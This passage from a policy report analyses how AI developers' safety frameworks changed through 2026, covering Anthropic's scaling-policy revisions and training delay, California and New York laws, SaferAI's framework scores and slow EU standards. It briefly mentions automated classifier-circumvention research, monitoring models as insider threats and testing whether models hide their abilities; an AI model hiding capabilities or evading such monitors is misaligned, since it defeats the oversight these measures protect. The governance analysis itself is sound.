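Anthropic may revise the policy again at any time. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. By July it had revised the policy four more times. The most substantial change to oversight came in version 3.2, which let the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz's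 *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR reviewed one section of the report.

### A threshold that kept needing a better definition

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the policy both redefined the threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly be a large part of the cause of this speedup.

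Version 3.1 clarified that "twice as fast" refers to progress, not researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and make training 3 times as efficient. The combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Progress is twice as fast only if a single year brings the 81-fold gain, and doubling researchers' productivity may produce much less than that.

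Version 3.4 also excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but AI keeps it at a factor of 9, then AI has doubled the pace, because the same gain would otherwise take two years. The company is still advancing no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wanted the threshold to identify progress that feeds on itself, an idea it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

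The change took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the August report's assessment date for the company's models. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

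In a wider investigation published in November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its share sale, which Zinner quotes. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think any current model had reached the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results show acceleration only after the research behind them has finished. But a forecast is harder to check, and Anthropic did not publish enough of its evidence for outsiders to check this one. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment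 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

The declaration had limited consequences under version 3.4. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for threats from staff and models. They also include ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. A heavily redacted Risk Report now also needs a full external review. But the company does not have to stop training while it carries out these plans.

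The result might have been different under version 2.2. That version had a threshold for dramatic acceleration that required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without them. The older threshold measured progress differently, so the same evidence might not have met it. If it had, Anthropic would have had to pause or reach a level of security that it had never fully defined.

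### The steps of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down, though the policy did not require it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

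Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow the loop of models helping to build more powerful models, which the automated research threshold was meant to detect.

These steps are not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes them as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current. That version allows the company to pause whenever it thinks this is wise, so the delay does not conflict with it. But Anthropic could cut the delay from 14 days to two without a Board vote, a changelog entry or a published reason.

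The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model when no rule forces it to, but weaker evidence that it would do so at a large loss to itself. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market next opened.

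### Did Anthropic learn, or did it give way?

Nearly all of these revisions make sense as lessons from experience. Nobody had run such a policy before 2023, and some of its numbers were little more than guesses. The three-month interval led to hurried tests, and the sixfold buffer required more precision than the science allowed. A badly chosen commitment can also make a company less safe by taking staff away from more serious weaknesses to meet the exact terms of the rule. Anthropic always described the policy as a living document, and it disclosed lapses as small as a three-day delay that outsiders could hardly have discovered. When its tests became ambiguous in May 2025, it chose the stricter safeguards. In November it declared that the research threshold had been met, though it could probably have justified waiting. If it had kept its promise to pause even if others did not, developers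 with weaker safeguards might have taken the lead.

A critic can make a serious case against Anthropic from the same record. Anthropic excluded insiders from its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that needed it. It missed a testing deadline and then doubled the interval between tests. It gave up the promise to pause just as its models approached the levels that might have required a pause. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so competition was foreseeable, and the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Meanwhile, the company benefited from its reputation. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice Anthropic was known for. Anthropic has dropped commitments that could have stopped a launch, and its new ones are mostly to publish things.

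The changelog gives the company's final reasons but not when it arrived at them, so the dates of internal drafts would help to decide between these accounts. If Anthropic's staff proposed excluding insiders months before Opus 4 launched, using the argument about jailbreaks that the company later published, the timing was probably a coincidence. If they proposed it after security staff reported that they could not meet the standard by launch, the critic's account is much stronger.

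It also matters whether a new rule does the same job as the one it replaced. The affirmative case in version 2.0 did so fairly well, since it led to stricter safeguards for Opus 4. The informal estimates that replaced the sixfold buffer are a weaker substitute. Nothing in version 3 replaces the default pause, unless the disclosures change what the company does.

There is some early evidence that a non-binding goal can still produce work, at least when it doesn't require the company to delay a product. Anthropic promised an automated method for finding ways around its classifiers that would match or exceed everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic's risk reports have a more mixed record. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D”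 section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An outside reviewer could at least identify the gap, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to change its plans in response.

For the changes to testing in version 2.0, the evidence favours the view that Anthropic learned. On the later removal of the default pause, the two accounts largely agree about what happened. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels because it did not expect to be able to meet their requirements alone. The accounts differ on whether a promise that a company can keep only by stopping was badly designed or was working as intended. A company should probably not be the only judge of that question about its own promise.

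### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives company frameworks some legal force. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined by training compute and revenue. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

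The law lists the subjects that the framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address them. The company must describe, for example, how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and what leads it to update the framework. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". As with the EU Code's definition of best practice, much depends on what the industry accepts.

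The main deadlines and penalties are as follows:

| Event | Duty of a large developer |
|---|---|
| Every year | Review the framework and update it as appropriate |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from using models inside the company |
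| Critical safety incident | Report it to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Violation, including failure to follow its own framework | Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Given the law's $500 million revenue test, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. A company might therefore treat a single Californian fine as a cost of doing business, although fines for several violations would add up and a lawsuit could damage its reputation.

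The law's basic weakness is that it enforces a framework the company writes itself. Suppose a company's framework requires outside testing before every major release, and the testers are running late. If the company releases its model anyway, it breaks the law. If it first changes "before every major release" to "where practicable" and publishes its reasons within 30 days, it probably complies. The Attorney General can object if the reasons are false or misleading, but the statute does not require good reasons. The 30-day window may also let a company apply the weaker text before the public sees it. Anthropic holds itself to a stricter rule, which requires it to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

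Even a promise that stays in a company's framework may be hard to enforce if it is loosely worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives companies a reason to write them vaguely, or to promise only what they are certain to deliver.

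Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a document separate from the framework the law requires. Anthropic addresses SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the law's definitions to such separate texts. When Anthropic removed the default pause in February 2026, it was therefore changing a voluntary policy. The law's duty to justify material changes may not have applied, but Anthropic published its reasons anyway. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements is wider, because it covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. It could apply to a Risk Report, or to an essay announcing a delay that never took place.

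Supporters of the law can reply that it lets the public see when a company weakens its framework. Without the law, a company could publish a strict framework, ignore it and let everyone assume it still applied. Under SB 53, the company has to follow its framework or change it publicly, and a change gives employees, customers and legislators a dated document to compare with the old one. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. This is an improvement over a purely voluntary policy. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 shows how much outsiders can learn when a company explains its changes.

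But the law makes changes in wording more visible than changes in practice. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, so an outsider could not have found it by comparing two versions of a framework. Visibility also doesn't help much if nobody can enforce a minimum standard. Amodei's proposed legislation would set one. It would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties and, according to Ortutay, would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

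New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law after amendments negotiated by the governor. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, with the power to make rules. The amendments removed a ban that was in the bill the legislature first passed in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had written in their frameworks.

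## Twelve company frameworks compared

Comparing companies is a practical way to find out what best practice currently is, because an outsider cannot learn from one company's policy history whether a competitor had already found something better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what twelve published frameworks share, such as tests for severe risks, information security and safeguards on released models. A list of shared practices is close to the EU Code's idea of best practice, but it does not show whether one company does something much better than the rest.

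*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but not kept it.

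### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The study scores each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". For every score, the researchers published their reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

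The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which thresholds it sets. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and whether it checks that they still work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge those decisions.

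Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since the older industries developed their practices over decades. A low score therefore does not show that a company ignored something its competitors were already doing.

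### The peer ceiling

To find out how much better companies could do now, the researchers calculated a "peer ceiling". They took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the same weights as before. An imaginary company would get this score if it copied the best provision for each criterion from among the twelve.

Three of the governance criteria show how this works. The scores below are from the study, but the averages weight the criteria equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

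| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' committee dedicated to risk | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Executive officer responsible for risk | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Average | 28 | 30 | 38 | 85 |

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has the highest average score of the three, at 38. But a company that combined three existing practices (G42's risk committee, Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's advisory committee) would score 85.

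A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This is a good answer to a company that calls one of these commitments impractical, because a competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that the practices would work together. If a company had all three of the bodies in the table, its staff might not know which one was responsible. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a practice that works for one company may not work for another.

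Companies borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in its footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months.

The distance between the median and the ceiling varies widely:

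| Dimension | Median (%) | Peer ceiling (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 54 | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16 | 47 | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17 | 39 | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the largest gap because companies can borrow practices from other industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so good provisions exist, but most AI companies have not adopted them. Nobody has an equally mature method for measuring the risk from an AI model or deciding how much of it is acceptable, and even the best provisions on that dimension are poor. The scores for safeguards also fit this explanation. The ceiling is 74 per cent for protecting models from theft, where companies can draw on ordinary computer security, but only 40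 per cent for preventing misuse of a released model.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of experience with corporate governance, yet they scored only 25 and 21 per cent on it. They may have left good arrangements out of their frameworks, or felt less pressure to write them down because their models were less advanced.

SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, a connection disclosed in the study. This matters because, of the twelve frameworks, only G42's fully describes a risk committee at management level. Without G42, the governance ceiling would fall from 75 to about 70 per cent, but the governance gap would still be much larger than the others.

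The study treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leading developers, but other companies earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading developers may be able to learn from smaller companies. However, a company that is not close to building a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop work on one.

### Unknown risks and unexplained changes

To last, a framework needs a way to notice dangers that its authors did not think of, and almost none of the twelve has one. Nine companies scored 0 on finding unknown kinds of risk before release, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10 at most. The frameworks mostly list a few known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and organise their tests around them.

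The peer ceiling for this is therefore about 10 per cent, but the industry has done better in the past. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI had a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Comparing only current documents misses good practices that companies have since dropped. The EU Code now requires open-ended testing, so its signatories have to do more than most of these frameworks promise.

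Meta has the best plans for the period after release. It plans to hold periodic exercises and workshops to look for new threats, and would design new tests for any it found. Most companies pay little attention to changes outside their own models. Ten of the twelve scored 10 or less on tracking changes such as whether attackers are becoming more skilled or whether it is getting cheaper to draw out a model's full capabilities.

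Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, and both lost points. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating" research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version compares progress with unspecified "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the new version, xAI no longer commits to outside testing and "may" notify law enforcement.

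The companies may have had good reasons for these revisions. A doubling of research speed may have been the wrong threshold, and a council may have been about to change its name. But neither company published a changelog explaining the revisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies learned something or weakened their commitments. The new wording is also harder to apply, because people could measure whether progress had doubled but might never agree on whether it was substantially faster than historical rates. Changelogs would be an easy way to explain such revisions, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish them.

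### Clauses tied to competitors

Several frameworks measure a company's risk against what its competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that offers no more help than a rival's may not reach it. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

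OpenAI's framework sets out its clause in more detail. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. If another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

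- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI argues that the other developer has already raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. A refusal from OpenAI prevents less harm if a criminal can get the same help from an unprotected model. Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A competitor without such monitoring can offer a cheaper product, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

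This reasoning is sound for one company making one decision, but less so when several companies apply it. Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models. A and B have safeguards that stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, while C releases its model with safeguards that stop only 80. A and B each lower their standard to 90, arguing that criminals will use C's model anyway. Each is still more protective than C and can argue that its own change adds little risk. But a criminal whom C bans can now get help from A or B more easily than before. If C then lets its standard slip to 60, A and B can lower theirs again, so the least careful company's standard influences everyone else's.

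OpenAI's third condition limits the decline in safeguards. Each company must keep stronger safeguards than the one it cites, so A and B cannot use the clause to undercut each other and can only weaken their safeguards by citing a company like C. If C improves its safeguards, A and B presumably have to improve theirs too. The framework does not cover what happens if C withdraws its model, which would leave A and B with the weakest safeguards on the market.

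OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards partly because of a competitor without announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it, but such clauses have become hard to avoid. GovAI describes the main justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a collective action problem, in which the level of danger depends on what every developer does. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate. A legal minimum would remove much of the case for these clauses, because C could not lawfully have released its model with such weak safeguards.

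### What the scores miss

The main weakness of the SaferAI study is that it scores companies' documents rather than their conduct. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests. A company that makes detailed promises and breaks them can outscore one that works carefully and publishes little. Scores like these reward detailed promises, whereas California's law may encourage vague ones.

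A company's commitment may be inadequate even if the company keeps it. A framework earns points for defining a capability threshold, but the threshold may be so high that a model becomes dangerous well before reaching it. A company can also score well for hiring outside auditors who lack the expertise to find anything. The researchers acknowledge that they could not detect such problems without internal documents and evidence of how the safeguards perform.

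The rankings also depend on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because the four dimensions count equally. If governance counted for 10 per cent and each of the others for 30 per cent, OpenAI would lead by about 33 to 31. What the raters assess matters even more. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch also assessed work outside the frameworks, such as published safety research. The scores for individual criteria are therefore more useful than the overall rankings, because companies can use them to find specific provisions to copy.

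The peer ceiling leaves out any practice that no company has adopted. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None states how much risk it will accept in figures for both probability and severity, such as less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. The ceiling is therefore zero on both criteria. The study still identifies these gaps because its criteria come from risk management in other industries. But AI developers also need practices that industries such as aviation never had to develop, including tests for whether a model is hiding its abilities.

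### Asking experts instead

Another way to identify best practice is to ask experts what companies should do, whether or not any company does it yet. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, before Anthropic published the first framework. They wrote that best practices had "not yet emerged" for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

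Of 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 answered a survey of 50 statements about what the companies should do. Agreement was high. For example, 98 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders audit their models, restrict how people use them, and have testers attack them to find weaknesses.

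The survey was useful when there were no frameworks to compare, and many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that the survey found experts supported. These practices are broad enough to apply to today's models, but that breadth limits what a company can do with them. An expert who wants a two-day test and one who wants a two-month test can both agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities. The twelve companies mostly accept such general ideas, but their frameworks lose points on details such as how often to test and who can stop a release.

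Consensus also depends on whom the researchers ask. The 41 experts who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic, and company staff may hesitate to endorse a practice that would be expensive for their employer. A new survey would be most useful for practices whose peer ceiling is close to zero. For instance, experts could judge several ways of stating an acceptable level of risk before any company adopts one.

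### Have frameworks improved?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on a wider range of safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June. They graded safety frameworks on the same four dimensions as SaferAI. Seven of the companies also appeared in a 2025 edition of the index.

| Company | Framework grade, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
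|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

Five of the seven companies improved and only xAI declined. This is modest evidence of progress, because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a higher grade to a particular change in a framework, although they can with SaferAI's scores. Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation, since the company has no published framework.

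The July edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases depending on what competitors did. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet all four received higher grades for their frameworks than in 2025. The institute found the documents more complete, though some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

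An average can hide the loss of an important commitment. In SaferAI's scheme, the policy on halting development carries only about 3 per cent of the total weight. Anthropic scored 50 on it, so deleting the policy would have lowered the company's overall score by less than 2 points. It could have regained those points by describing its committees in more detail. A better scheme would report the halting policy separately, because the other commitments matter much less if a company can go ahead after failing to meet them.

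Anyone repeating the SaferAI study would also have to decide which documents to count. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its Preparedness Framework, and it addresses legal requirements, including those of the EU AI Act. The company says the two documents together describe its practices, so scoring only one would miss some of those practices.

Practice can also change before either document does. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest level. It said it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and Constantin reported that the company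 was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it and described the safeguards it would require. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, which does not specify safeguards for that level.

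## Formal technical standards and their slow pace

A European harmonised standard takes years to produce because experts from many countries have to agree on the text and the European Commission has to approve it, whereas a company can change its own safety framework within days. But a company that follows a harmonised standard gets legal protection that it can't get by following its own framework or the EU Code.

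### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The Commission first sends a request to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The request identifies the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. If CEN and CENELEC accept it, a technical committee writes the text. Their committee for AI, JTC 21, has existed since 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. The drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and they add an annex that links the requirements to the legal provisions they support.

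The draft then goes to a public enquiry, where national standards bodies and anyone else interested can comment. After that, the national bodies normally vote on the final text.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said its checks before citation include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people can reproduce the tests. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after the citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

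Once the European Commission has cited a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have to prove otherwise. Suppose an inspector doubts that the maker of a tool for ranking job applicants has adequate procedures for correcting faults. Without a standard, the maker has to defend its procedures point by point. If it follows a cited standard on quality management, the inspector has to show what is wrong with them. The maker would still have to show that its rankings are accurate, because the standard covers only quality management.

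EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process, and its history shows roughly how long each step takes. The dates for the draft come from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), those for the vote from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and those for adoption and citation from Digital Policy Alert.

| Step | When EN 18286 completed it | Approximate time |
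|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | |
| Drafting | October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry, revision and vote | 11 June 2026 | 8 months |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission's assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

Drafting took about 70 per cent of the 41 months. The Commission had originally wanted the standards by April 2025, six months before this draft was ready for public comment. A quicker vote or assessment would therefore not have met the deadline.

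### The late standards for high-risk systems

All the standards the Commission has requested for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants. They do not cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruitment agent on Claude can use EN 18286 for the agent, but Anthropic cannot use the standard to show that Claude meets Article 55.

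The Commission made its first request before the EU had finished writing the Act. It issued a replacement, known as M/613, in June 2025 to match the final law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- record keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
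- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, which means checking that a system meets the requirements

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed it, as they had missed the first.

The Commission described the subject as "technically complex and novel". When its staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The committee could not simply adopt ISO 42001 for quality management, because the Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's.

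In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

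A year later, EN 18286 was still the only standard with a citation, and the rest were in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026. The quality management standard probably came first because it mostly describes a management process, which needs less agreement on how to test an AI system than a standard on accuracy or robustness does. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may soon have to extend or replace the request again.

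The delays also changed the law. Companies were due to comply with the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, when they would have had no cited standard to follow. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

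The postponement was fair to companies that had been waiting for the standards. But people who apply for jobs through these systems will now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Slow standards do less damage when the law can take effect without them, as it did for general-purpose models, whose providers could follow the Code instead.

### No request yet for general-purpose models

Article 40 of the AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, with the same presumption of compliance. But the Commission must request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", and for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

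The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* explains that the Commission wants to test the Code first, so no successor to the Code is being prepared for now. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would be cited in mid-2030. By then, the Code should have gone through two of its regular reviews.

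A standard would improve on the Code by giving providers more legal certainty and by having a committee with many members from outside the industry, rather than the providers, decide what counts as good practice.

However, a standard could also lower the required level of testing, because M/613 defines the state of the art less strictly than the Code does. M/613 defines it as a stage of technology based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". A provider that signed the Code would probably have to test a model's hacking ability on a replica network as soon as research had convincingly shown that this worked better than puzzles. Under M/613's definition, the provider could argue that the test was not yet accepted practice. If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models and reuses this definition, it should make an exception for testing.

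### Why two laboratories may disagree

Bisconti and Galisai attribute much of the difficulty to the technology itself, because a model's varying outputs can lead independent laboratories to different results.

For example, suppose a standard requires a model to refuse at least 190 of 200 dangerous requests. A model that refuses each request with a probability of 95.5 per cent will refuse 191 on average, which is enough to pass, but it will fail about 29 per cent of the time by chance. If two laboratories test it separately, there is a 41 per cent chance that one will pass it and the other fail it.

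The laboratories can largely solve this problem by using more requests. With 20,000 requests and the same pass rate of 95 per cent, the model would almost never fail by chance. Bisconti and Galisai would also have laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and computers, along with confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have affected a result.

Larger samples do not help if the laboratories are measuring different things. A small change in the test data can sharply reduce a model's performance, and harmful behaviour may appear only with a particular combination of prompts and tools. If one laboratory connects the model to a web browser and the other tests it as a chatbot, both could get precise but different answers. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a ready-made test environment that outsiders can run. This would make results easier to reproduce,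 but every laboratory would then miss any problem that the provider's set-up fails to detect.

Frequent model updates make the problem worse, because a laboratory's result applies only to the version it tested. Bisconti and Galisai propose that each provider document in advance which changes call for a new evaluation, and that testers periodically update their collections of simulated attacks. These proposals are sensible, but a standard that takes years to write cannot easily include a collection of attacks that changes so often.

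### A stable standard with a changing list of methods

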